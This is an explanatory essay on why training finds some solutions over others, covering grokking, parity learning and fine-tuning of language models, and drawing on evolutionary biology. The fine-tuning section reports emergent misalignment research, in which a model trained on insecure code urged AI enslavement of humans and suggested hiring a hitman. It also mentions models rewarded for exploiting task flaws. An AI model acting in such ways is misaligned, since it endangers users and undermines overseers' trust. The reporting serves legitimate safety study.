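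Changing the input distribution can help even without intermediate answers. Suppose each bit is +1 with a probability of 90% instead of 50%, so that its average is 0.8. For a three-bit parity, the average of the label times a relevant bit is then 0.8² = 0.64, because that bit is multiplied by itself, which gives 1. For an irrelevant bit, the average is 0.8⁴ = 0.41. With evenly distributed bits, both averages are zero. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) shows that the signal is weak for any class of target functions that are nearly independent of each other, not just parity, and with any standard network or loss, unless the input distribution is carefully tuned. Recent attacks on a cryptographic problem called learning with errors tuned the input distribution in this way.

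### Grokking as late arrival

In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but does badly on new ones for a long time, until its test accuracy suddenly rises. Barak and colleagues saw this when they trained networks on parity using SGD with weight decay and a small, reused set of examples. The network first memorized the labels and found the relevant bits much later. A short run therefore ends at the memorizing solution, even though the same network, data and optimizer reach the general rule in a longer run.

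In 2023, Vikrant Varma and others proposed an explanation based on the efficiency of circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation. One circuit memorizes the training examples and another computes the general rule. Weight decay favours whichever produces equally confident outputs with smaller weights. Memorizing more examples takes larger weights, but the weights needed for the general rule stay the same size. For example, if memorization needed 0.1 units of squared weight per example and the rule needed 100 units in total, the rule would need less than memorization above 1,000 examples. The network would still learn the rule late if the rule's circuit grew more slowly. This resembles the compression argument for shortcuts, with weight size in place of description length.

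Varma's group tested the idea by further training networks that had already generalized, this time on fewer examples than the crossover point. Test accuracy collapsed, as the theory predicts. This is strong evidence that the weight norm each circuit needs matters in small transformers that do modular arithmetic. But the theory assumes that the general circuit grows slowly and doesn't explain why.

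In 2025, Xiaotian Zhang and others argued in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* that small weights are not essential. They compared memorization to cooling a liquid so quickly that it sets as a glass, and the later generalization to the glass slowly relaxing into a more stable state. They counted settings of the weights, much as Yang and colleagues did, and found far more general solutions than memorizing ones, with no bottleneck on the way to the general ones. They also built an optimizer that reached general solutions with large weights and no delay. If this holds up, weight decay can't fully explain grokking.

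The delay also depends on the update rule. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) proposes a rule that evens out the speed of learning in different directions, much as spectral gradient descent does. With this rule, a two-layer network typically generalized after a few epochs on parities of two bits out of 400, three out of 100 and four out of 50. In the routing task, by contrast, equal speeds kept the network from finding the general solution.

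### Starting points that lead to bad solutions

The ResNet18 experiment by Liu and colleagues showed that training can also miss a good solution that it normally reaches easily. To create a bad starting point, the researchers made several copies of each training image, blanked out a random subset of the pixels in each copy, gave every copy a random label and trained the network on these copies. This method doesn't require the true labels. They tried it on four types of network and several image datasets. Test accuracy fell by up to 40 percentage points, and it fell further when they made more copies of each image.

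The bad solutions are not especially far from an ordinary random start. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the network that had memorized random labels was at a relative distance of 0.87 from the random start, and the ordinary solution was at 0.95. So distance alone can't explain why training normally avoids the bad solutions.

| Addition to plain SGD | Test accuracy, random start | Test accuracy, bad start |
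|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Altered images | 93.4% | 89.4% |

Any one of these additions repaired most of the damage. Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularization changes the path training takes while it is still far from any solution, as well as which solution it reaches. However, momentum does not penalize complex functions, yet it almost completely closed the gap between the two starts, so part of the repair may come from larger movements.

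To estimate how quickly the influence of initialization on SGD fades, Das and colleagues sum the squared learning rate over all steps and divide by the batch size. Extending a run from 300 to 5,000 epochs multiplies this quantity by about 17, while raising the learning rate tenfold multiplies it by 100. This fits their finding that longer training barely helped but a higher learning rate did. With batches of 16 images, raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1 cut the spread in test accuracy between initialization scales from 22.8 points to 4.5.

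### The same picture from different networks

In the examples so far, training missed solutions that compute a different function from the one it learned. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) ask in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* whether training also misses good ways of computing the same function. They compare networks trained by SGD with networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked.

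Each Picbreeder image comes from a small network that takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour. An evolutionary algorithm changed the weights and added units and connections, and people picked which images would have offspring. Nobody set a target in advance. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar's team rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes, then used SGD to train a conventional network to produce the same picture.

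Because the input is only a position, each hidden unit's activity across all positions forms a picture, and the researchers could use these pictures to see how each network built up the skull. They describe the evolved network as close to a "unified factored representation", in which one part of the network handles each regularity, such as symmetry, and separate features stay separate. The SGD network had what they call a "fractured entangled representation", in which several disconnected pieces handled the same regularity and also affected unrelated parts of the picture. Varying individual weights produced meaningful variations of the image far more readily in the evolved networks than in the SGD networks.

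The outputs are the same at every pixel, so test accuracy can't reveal this difference. The difference could matter when someone trains the network further or uses it to make something new. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the same problem may limit generalization, creativity and continued learning in large models, but their evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw one picture. Nobody can inspect every input to a language model in this way. A language model is also trained on a huge variety of examples, which might favour shared parts.

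The two networks also differ in more than the training algorithm. The evolved network grew from a simpler one and passed through many other images with no fixed target, while the SGD network had a fixed structure and one goal from the start. The evolutionary process had also already found the skull image, which may favour the evolved network. Kumar and colleagues expect evolutionary algorithms to produce fractured representations too when they pursue a single fixed goal, and they think SGD might avoid them if used in a more open-ended way.

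*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tests the update rule more cleanly, though it measures a different internal property. On a parity of three bits out of 20, with about 2,000 training examples, networks reached 100% test accuracy under both a standard rule and one that equalizes credit within the network. The equalizing rule raised a measure of how widely the network shares the computation from 0.15 to 0.96, and made the network more robust to random deletions. With about 300 training examples, sharing rose from 0.08 to 0.89, but test accuracy fell from 100% to 98.8%. Each result averages only three runs, but the update rule clearly affected how the network computed parity even when test accuracy stayed the same.

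## Which solutions does fine-tuning of language models reach?

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples. Most of the networks in the earlier sections started from random weights, but fine-tuning starts from weights that already produce fluent text. Many different changes to those weights would fit the new examples, and the one that training reaches depends largely on what lies close to the starting model.

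In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies the answers. The loss on an example is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the supplied answer. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program or a person scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to possible answers. Training is on-policy when the current version of the model writes the answers it learns from.

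Closeness can refer to the weights or to the outputs. The usual measure for outputs is the KL divergence between two policies P and Q, summed over all possible answers y:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × ln(P(y) / Q(y))

The KL divergence between two policies is zero when they are identical. Otherwise, it can depend on their order. Suppose a model gives good advice 90% of the time and bad advice otherwise, and fine-tuning changes this to 50% each. KL(new‖start) is then 0.51, while KL(start‖new) is 0.37.

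### Narrow training and broad misalignment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. On new coding tasks, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. For instance, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

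The same insecure code did not have this effect when the user in the training examples had asked for it, such as for teaching. The code alone therefore can't explain the result. The effect also appeared in a model that had only been pre-trained, so it doesn't depend on the later training that makes a model a polite assistant.

Before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be, and the researchers rated the actual results highly surprising, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. Owain Evans, one of the team, described this to 80,000 Hours as "a little survey", so it is modest evidence of expert opinion, but he also knew of no theoretical argument that had predicted the effect.

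The training examples fit at least two rules, "write insecure code" and "be malicious", so they don't determine which one a model learns. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, therefore treat the effect as a case study in inductive bias. They ask whether a model can learn the narrow rule and, if so, why training doesn't normally reach it.

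### Training the narrow solution

The team worked mainly with bad medical advice. In its early experiments, a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice on other topics didn't separate the two behaviours. The model still became broadly misaligned when a sixth of the examples were bad. The general misalignment disappeared when only about one in 13 was bad, but by then the model gave bad advice on less than 5% of medical questions.

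The researchers got the narrow behaviour by training the model on bad medical advice with an added loss penalty for KL divergence between its outputs and the original model's on similar questions about other subjects, such as finance. The resulting model gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions and no misaligned answers to the general questions, so the model can represent the narrow solution.

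To compare the solutions, the team trained small add-ons to one layer of the model and left the original weights fixed. The simplest add-on was a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the layer's activations. The others were LoRA adapters, which add a low-rank matrix, here of rank 1 or 32, to a weight matrix.

The team measured an add-on's efficiency by how low a training loss it reached for its size. They multiplied each trained add-on by a range of factors and recorded the loss on the medical examples at each scale. The general solution usually reached its lowest loss at a smaller norm than the narrow solution did, and that loss was below the narrow solution's lowest.

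For stability, they mixed noise into each add-on x:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) × x + ε × y

Here y is random noise at right angles to x, and ε sets its strength. At ε = 0.1, for example, the result keeps 99.5% of x. The loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one at every noise level and with all three kinds of add-on.

Finally, the researchers took models that had learned the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training. The steering vectors and the adapters both drifted back to general misalignment. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of losses, since adding any penalty tends to make the rest of the loss worse. If the narrow solution had been stable under the ordinary loss, training would have stayed there, but the models kept it only while the penalty was applied.

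In emergent misalignment, training reaches a general solution that is worse for the designer, who wanted at most a model that gives bad medical advice, but better by the training loss, which is the only measure that training uses. Training therefore does not settle for an easy solution over a better one, as it did with Shah's networks, which relied on a noisy linear feature and missed a solution that was also more accurate on ordinary test data. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans suggests a related reason for the effect: the examples reward malicious behaviour in one domain, and nothing in the training pushes the model to stay aligned elsewhere.

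The general solution also needs a smaller change to the weights, but its outputs had about twice the KL divergence from the original model's, even on medical questions. Pre-training may be why such a small change to the weights affects the model's behaviour so much. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on misaligned data amplified internal features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening single features in aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million documents from a pre-training collection for the sources of these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

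### The cost of a condition

The general rule may have a lower loss on medical questions, even though both rules produce bad advice there, because it is easier to represent. Another possible explanation is that a conditional rule has to decide whether a question is medical, and its mistakes add a lot to the loss.

Suppose the general rule gives every bad answer in the training set a probability of 90%. Its loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.11. The conditional rule gives the bad answer a probability of 99% when it detects a medical question, but it fails to detect 5% of them and gives the bad answer a probability of only 1% in those cases. Its average probability is higher than the general rule's, at 94%, but its average loss is 0.24, more than twice as high, because the loss on each missed question is −ln 0.01, or 4.6.

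Language models are very good at telling whether a question is medical, but this explanation only requires them to be slightly unsure. If a model is 95% sure that a question about jaw pain is medical rather than dental, the conditional rule requires it to lower its confidence in the bad answer accordingly, while the unconditional rule does not. The explanation therefore predicts that a narrowly trained model will be less confident in its bad advice when a question is less obviously medical. That would be easy to check, and until someone does, the explanation is plausible but unproven. It also doesn't explain why bad medical advice and praise for dictators share a direction in the model.

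### How general is the general solution?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from the training data. They took 822 prompts to which a model could plausibly give a harmful answer. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt's internal representation was from the average representation of the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the models and scored their answers for harmfulness. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, so prompts that resembled the training data tended to get more harmful answers. In the original models, the correlation was only −0.07.

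Predictions for single prompts would be weaker than these correlations suggest, because the researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that worked best. In the three advice data sets, open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to the training data, so open-endedness could explain part of the effect there, though not for insecure code.

The format of the data also mattered. When the team rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. Betley's group had found a related effect of answer format, as its insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers when asked to reply in the form of Python code.

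Soligo and colleagues reported that models trained on different harmful data sets converge on the same internal direction for misalignment. Li's team confirmed this only for data sets with similar formats. In one model, the directions learned from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated), but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing a medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction learned from insecure code raised them to 15.3%.

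Other researchers doubt how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the lengths were matched, the models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly. The essay *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* argues that in some answers counted as general misalignment, the model is just bringing up the subject it was trained on in response to open questions.

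This is consistent with the finding that the narrow solution to the medical task has a higher loss and is less stable. But "general misalignment" is a poor name for a single solution, because how far the behaviour spreads depends on the training data. It spreads most to prompts that the starting model already represented as similar to the training prompts.

### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much a model forgets when it learns something new through SFT and through RL. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The RL reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. They tested the models on unrelated tasks and found that, at the same performance on the new task, the models trained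 with RL had forgotten much less.

To find out why, the team built a task small enough to train a network on to completion. The network is given a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity (odd or even). For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct, which means many different policies score 100%. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and the team measured forgetting by how much of that ability it lost.

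Forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against KL(start‖new) on the new task, regardless of training method. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variance in forgetting in the digit task and 71% in the language models. In the digit task, the size of the weight change explained only 34–58%, depending on the measure used. The change in outputs therefore predicts forgetting better than the change in weights.

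RL tends to stay close to the starting network, as a simple example shows. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the starting network answers 4 with a probability of 50%, 8 with 10% and 9 with 40%, and that RL rewards both 4 and 8. If RL only removes the 9 and scales up the other two answers in proportion, the probabilities become 83% for 4 and 17% for 8. SFT instead trains the network to copy whatever labels the developer supplies.

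| New policy | KL(new‖start) |
|---|---|
| 83% "4", 17% "8" | 0.51 |
| Always "4" | 0.69 |
| Always "8" | 2.30 |

All three policies are always correct, and the first is as close to the starting policy as a perfect policy can be. In general, the smallest divergence a perfect policy can have from the starting policy is ln(1/c), where c is the starting probability of a correct answer. Only the policy that keeps the correct answers in their original proportions achieves it. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to this closest perfect policy, provided that there are finitely many possible answers, the available policies form a convex set (any mixture of two is also available), and some technical conditions hold. The policies that a neural network can compute don't generally form a convex set, so the theorem is only a guide to what happens in language models.

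The theorem and the forgetting curve also use opposite directions of KL, so the theorem doesn't explain the curve, though in the digit task the theorem's direction, KL(new‖start), predicted forgetting almost as well (93% of the variance). The curve uses KL(start‖new), which in the example is infinite for all three policies because none of them ever answers 9. Trained networks never reach a probability of exactly zero, so they avoid this problem.

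The best evidence for the theory is an experiment in which SFT caused even less forgetting than RL. The researchers calculated which correct labels for the digit task would keep the network closest to its starting point, and trained it on those. SFT on answers from a model already trained with RL matched RL. So the advantage of RL comes from the answers it trains on.

### Answers from the current model

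Working at the same time, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with larger language models in *Retaining by Doing*. The table gives their results for a Llama model with eight billion parameters. GRPO is an RL method that compares each sampled answer with others to the same question. "Gain" is the rise in accuracy on the trained task, and "drop" is the average fall on other tasks, both in percentage points.

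| Trained task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

RL differs from SFT in several ways, so the team tested these differences separately. GRPO often includes a KL penalty, but removing it made little difference except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. A simpler RL method that doesn't compare answers learned less but also forgot little. This left on-policy data as the remaining explanation for why RL forgets less. Shenfeld's team had already reached the same conclusion from a different comparison. In their tests, RL that learned only from correct answers behaved like GRPO, while a method that learned from both correct and incorrect answers written by other models behaved like SFT.

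The training answers can be slightly out of date. When Chen's team had the model write new answers at the start of each epoch and trained it on the correct ones with SFT, it forgot little or nothing. But forgetting was severe when the starting model wrote all the answers in advance.

That last result doesn't fit a simple reading of RL's Razor. Correct answers sampled from the starting model follow exactly the distribution of the perfect policy closest to that model, so training on them should keep the model close to where it started. But a small Llama model trained this way on general knowledge reached a KL divergence of 39, compared with 4 under GRPO, and its accuracy on other tasks fell by 34.6 points. One likely reason is that the model overfitted the few answers it saw for each question, whereas on-policy training keeps replacing the answers with new ones.

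KL divergence also predicted forgetting less well here, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and tasks. The same small Llama model moved further when it learned from another model's answers (a divergence of 48) but forgot less (28.9 points). Chen's team estimated these divergences from only 100 examples, so some of the disagreement could be noise. Good evidence supports the benefit of on-policy data, but not the claim that divergence alone determines forgetting.

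Li and colleagues cite work in which models became broadly misaligned after RL rewarded them for exploiting flaws in their tasks. So the general solution's larger KL divergence doesn't ensure that RL avoids emergent misalignment. A preference for nearby policies can't keep a model narrow if learning the rewarded behaviour also produces a broader pattern of behaviour.

### Does reinforcement learning find anything new?

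If RL stays close to its start, it might only make a model more reliable at what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this on models trained to solve problems whose answers a program can check. They used pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of at least one success is

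1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A base model (the model before RL) might solve each of two problems 2% of the time. After RL, it might solve the first 90% of the time and the second never. With one attempt per problem, RL would raise the average score from 2% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the RL model would solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models from 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RL models were well ahead with one attempt, but in mathematics the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did extend the range of problems a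 model could solve.

Lucky guesses can't easily explain the result. In programming, an answer has to pass a set of tests, which is nearly impossible by chance. In mathematics, the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school-level problems that the models solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25.

The experiments show that RL often concentrates probability on solutions the base model already produced, sometimes at the expense of others. They provide less evidence about whether RL can go beyond those solutions. A base model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts will fail all 256 attempts 97% of the time, so pass@256 can't distinguish a missing solution from a rare one. Both kinds are hard for RL to reach, since training can reinforce only answers that the model samples. Yue and colleagues limit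 their conclusion to the RL methods of the time, and suggest that longer training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment could change the result.

In 2025, Mingjie Liu and others at Nvidia argued that earlier training runs had been too short. They reported that a small model trained for much longer beat its base model across a wide range of k, including on tasks the base model failed however many attempts it made. Changing the order of the tasks can also help, and so can revealing part of the answer, as in the chain of parities described earlier. The question was still disputed in June 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) took the opposite side from Yue's group in its title, which ends "Beyond the Base Model".

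## Why can evolution miss the fittest form?

Natural selection, like reinforcement learning, can work only with what has already appeared, so a form that arises often can become established instead of a fitter one that arises less often. Stoltzfus (2018), in *Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause*, illustrates this with a blind climbing robot. The robot reaches for a nearby hold and is more likely to shift its weight onto it if the hold is higher. If its left limbs reach more often than its right ones, it drifts left as it climbs. On a smooth dome it still gets to the summit, but on a jagged mountain it tends to get stuck on a peak to the left, even if a higher one lies to the right.

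### Two chances multiplied

Most useful mutations disappear soon after they arise. A new mutation starts in a single individual, which may leave no offspring through bad luck. In 1927, J. B. S. Haldane published an approximation for a mutation's chance of fixation, which means spreading to the whole population. The chance is about 2s when s, the mutation's selection coefficient, is small. Bearers of a mutation with s = 0.01 leave 1% more offspring on average, but the mutation has only about a 2% chance of fixation.

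Origin-fixation models multiply this chance by the rate at which the mutation arises:

R = N × μ × π

Here N is the number of individuals, μ is the chance per generation that the mutation arises in a given individual, and π is the chance that a new mutant reaches fixation. With N = 1,000, μ = 0.00001 and π = 0.02, a new mutant appears about once every 100 generations, and one reaches fixation about once every 5,000 generations.

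When two different changes are possible, N cancels out of the comparison:

odds of A over B = (μ of A / μ of B) × (π of A / π of B)

Suppose variant A arises by mutation ten times as often as variant B but has only a third of B's fitness advantage. The odds that A becomes fixed before B are 10 × 1/3, or about 3.3 to 1, so A, the less fit variant, fixes first about 77% of the time. Doubling a variant's mutation rate improves its odds as much as doubling its chance of fixation.

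Stronger selection doesn't change these odds if it increases both advantages by the same factor. Stoltzfus tested this in simulations in which the less fit variant had half the advantage of the fitter one but arose up to 1,000 times as often. In populations of 100 and 1,000, the results closely followed the formula, which gives odds of 8 to 1 in favor of the less fit variant when it arises 16 times as often. The odds stayed about the same when he varied the strength of selection 200-fold. In larger populations, the mutation rates still mattered, but less than the formula predicts.

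### Mutation as a weak pressure

According to an older argument, which Stoltzfus attributes to Ronald Fisher and Haldane, biases in mutation can't steer evolution because selection is so much stronger. Suppose half a population carries a variant with a 1% fitness advantage (s = 0.01). Selection raises its share by about 0.25 percentage points per generation. If mutation turns carriers back into non-carriers at a rate of 0.00001 per generation, it lowers the share by only 0.0005 points, so selection is 500 times as strong.

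The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that both variants are already present. *Bias in the Introduction of Variation as an Orienting Factor in Evolution* (Yampolsky and Stoltzfus, 2001) showed that the older conclusion depends on this assumption. Mutation also introduces variants that the population has never had, and a bias in that process can strongly affect the course of evolution even when mutation rates are tiny compared with selection coefficients.

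Stoltzfus compares the two situations to a buffet and a sushi conveyor belt. At the buffet, a customer who prefers cherry pie will take it even if apple pies outnumber cherry pies five to one. At the sushi bar, dishes pass one at a time, so a customer who prefers tuna may still eat more salmon than tuna if five salmon dishes pass for every tuna dish.

In his simulations, starting each variant at a frequency of just 0.5% removed almost all the effect of mutation bias. Once two variants are established, they compete directly and the difference between them compounds. If their fitness advantages are 0.02 and 0.01, the ratio of the fitter variant to the other grows by about 1% per generation, or about 19,000-fold in 1,000 generations. When the population has to wait for each variant to arise, the same difference in fitness only doubles the fitter variant's odds.

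The influence of mutation bias therefore depends on how many new mutants arise per generation (N × μ). Cano and colleagues describe simulations of protein evolution that measured this influence on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (fully proportional). It was close to 1 when N × μ was about 0.0001 and eventually fell to 0 as N × μ increased, with most of the drop occurring as N × μ went from 0.01 to 1.

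### Mutation bias and phenotype bias

Some kinds of mutation happen more often than others, which is called mutation bias. In many species, for example, mutations that swap the DNA letters A and G, or C and T, are more common than they would be if all single-letter changes were equally likely. Phenotype bias can exist even when all mutations are equally likely, because some phenotypes are produced by far more genotypes than others.

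Suppose a sequence has 12 letters, each of which can change to any of three others, giving 36 possible mutations. If all are equally likely, and nine produce form A while one produces form B, then A arises nine times as often as B. Differences in mutation rates can work against this bias. If the mutation that produces B happens three times as often as each of the others, A arises only three times as often as B.

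Biologists often study phenotype bias in RNA, a chain of four kinds of chemical letter (A, C, G and U). The chain folds back on itself as some of its letters pair up, and the pattern of pairs, called the secondary structure, strongly affects what the molecule can do. Here the sequence is the genotype and the structure is the phenotype. Software can predict the structure of a short sequence fairly well, so researchers can work out which structures mutations could have produced, including ones that don't occur in nature.

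Phenotype bias in RNA can be enormous. Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues (2021) report in *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* that, at a length of 20 letters, about ten billion times as many sequences fold into the most common structure as into the rarest. At 100 letters, the estimated ratio is more than 10⁵⁰. Mutation biases are typically much smaller.

Similar inequalities may affect a molecule's function as well as its shape. In *Emergence Biases in Molecular Evolution*, Fuqua and Vakirlis (2026) propose the term "emergence bias" for the way some genetic sequences tend to gain new functions when they mutate and others tend not to.

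### The arrival of the frequent

Schaper and Louis calculated how long a population has to wait for a new form. In their model, everyone starts with the same form, but mutations that leave the form unchanged let the population drift among its many genotypes. Let φ be the share of mutations from those genotypes that produce the new form. In a genetically diverse population, the median waiting time in generations is

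T = ln 2 / (N × L × μ × φ)

where L is the length of the sequence and μ is now the mutation rate per letter, so N × L × μ is the number of mutations per generation. With 20 mutations per generation, a form that makes up one in 1,000 mutations takes about 35 generations to appear. One that makes up one in a billion takes about 35 million.

If nearly all individuals have the same genotype, a larger population doesn't shorten the wait for a new form much, because mutations keep producing the same neighbouring genotypes. But the waiting time is still inversely proportional to φ, which is roughly proportional to the new form's share of all genotypes. This approximation is loose in RNA, since some common structures can't arise from a given starting structure by any single mutation.

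To test the theory, Schaper and Louis simulated 100 RNA molecules, each 20 letters long, for two billion generations. About 8,600 other structures were a single mutation away from at least one sequence with the starting structure. The most common ones appeared after about 1,000 generations, but more than 42% never appeared. The researchers estimated that finding them all would take more than ten trillion generations.

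They then added selection. A population of 1,000 RNA molecules, each 12 letters long, started with a structure that 1,932 sequences can produce. Two other structures were fitter. The common one arose from 6.7% of mutations to the starting structure (φ = 0.067) and had a fitness advantage of 0.002. The rare one arose from 0.15% (φ = 0.0015), and the researchers tried a range of larger advantages for it. No single mutation could turn either of these two structures into the other.

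The common structure was much more likely to reach fixation, even when the rare one was much fitter. At low mutation rates, the rare structure seldom appeared before the common one had taken over. Schaper and Louis call this effect "the arrival of the frequent".

The common structure arises about 45 times as often as the rare one, so under the origin-fixation formula the rare one would need a fitness advantage of about 0.09, 45 times the common one's, to have an even chance. Even that may not be enough, because the formula assumes that new variants arise at a constant rate. In the simulation, a population sometimes stayed for a long time on a sequence one mutation away from the common structure, which then arose repeatedly in quick succession and so had more chances to spread.

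A changing environment makes the problem worse. A form that would take a million generations to appear is no use to a population whose conditions change every 10,000 generations.

### Survival of the flattest

A form that many genotypes produce can also beat a fitter one after both have appeared. Such forms tend to be robust, meaning that most mutations leave them unchanged, so at high mutation rates they lose fewer of their offspring to harmful mutations.

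Suppose form A leaves 10% more offspring than form B, but half of A's mutant offspring die from their mutations, compared with a tenth of B's. If 1% of offspring carry a mutation, A grows by a factor of 1.1 × 0.995 = 1.09 per generation while B grows by 0.999, so A wins. If 30% of offspring carry a mutation, the factors are 0.935 for A and 0.97 for B, so B wins despite its lower fitness.

When the mutation rate is high, a robust form can outcompete a fitter but more fragile one. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest because, if we picture fitness as height, the robust form sits on a broad, flat hilltop and the fragile one on a narrow peak. The arrival of the frequent requires neither a high mutation rate nor direct competition between the two forms, since the fitter form does not appear in time to compete.

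Both effects occurred in Schaper and Louis's simulations. At higher mutation rates, the rare structure appeared fairly regularly but had trouble spreading because it was less robust, at least when its advantage was not too large. So when the common form wins, researchers can't tell which effect caused it without also checking whether the fitter form ever appeared.

### The shapes of natural RNA

Dingle and colleagues looked for signs of phenotype bias in nature. They generated millions of random RNA sequences, predicted their structures with folding software, and counted how often each structure occurred. They did the same with natural RNA sequences from the RNAcentral database that do not code for proteins. To get enough repeats to count, they grouped the structures into broad shapes that ignored small differences in base pairing.

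| Length in letters | Possible shapes | Shapes found in nature | Correlation between natural and random frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | about 10⁴ | 18 | 0.92 |
| 55 | about 10⁷ | 63 | 0.93 |
| 70 | about 10⁶ | 16 | 0.94 |
| 85 | about 10⁸ | 25 | 0.86 |
| 100 | about 10⁹ | 35 | 0.95 |
| 126 | about 10¹² | 68 | 0.92 |

The first two rows use a finer definition of shape than the others, and the correlations are between logarithms of the frequencies. The researchers randomly sampled a million of the roughly 7 × 10⁷⁵ possible sequences of 126 letters and found 224 of the 225 natural shapes. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024) note in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* that the 68 natural shapes at this length are all among the 96 most common of roughly a trillion possible shapes.

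The random sequences predict the natural frequencies surprisingly well, given that they had never been through natural selection. Dingle's team concludes that evolution mostly uses the shapes that mutation finds easily. Once a population has a shape that works well enough, selection mainly improves the details of the sequence.

One objection is that the natural frequencies could themselves reflect selection. Dingle and colleagues acknowledge that common shapes differ from rare ones in ways that may be useful, such as being more robust. If selection favoured robust shapes, it would favour many of those that random sampling produces most often. But a shape's robustness increases only with the logarithm of its frequency, so a shape 1,000 times as common is only moderately more robust. Selection for robustness could favour common shapes in general, but it seems unlikely to reproduce their frequencies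 over several orders of magnitude.

Selection for other properties is harder to rule out, because nobody knows the fitness of all the shapes not found in nature. The result also concerns only broad shapes. A random sequence with the right shape is unlikely to do a particular job in a cell, so selection must still have had a large effect on which sequences evolved.

A database may also over-represent the molecules that interest researchers. Transfer RNA, a cloverleaf-shaped molecule that helps build proteins, is more common in RNAcentral than random sampling predicts, and Dingle's team attributes this to the attention it has received. The overall pattern was similar in a second database, Rfam, which infers structures by comparing related sequences instead of folding each one. The match is therefore less likely to be an artifact of the database or the folding software.

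### Simple shapes in Dawkins's biomorphs

Martin and colleagues also found phenotype bias in biomorphs, a model of whole bodies. Biomorphs are branching stick figures that Richard Dawkins introduced in *The Blind Watchmaker* to show how much selection can achieve through small steps. He bred them on a computer by picking the ones he liked.

Nine whole-number genes determine each figure. The first eight set the directions and lengths of the lines, and the ninth sets the number of rounds of branching. Martin's team allowed seven values for each of the first eight genes and eight values for the ninth, which gives 46,118,408 genotypes. They drew the figure for every genotype on a grid of 30 × 30 pixels and found about 9.8 million different forms. Roughly nine million forms came from only two genotypes each, but some came from around 100,000.

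Forms with many genotypes were always simple, as measured by how short a program could describe the image, though some simple forms had few genotypes. The bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues applied to neural networks predicts this pattern.

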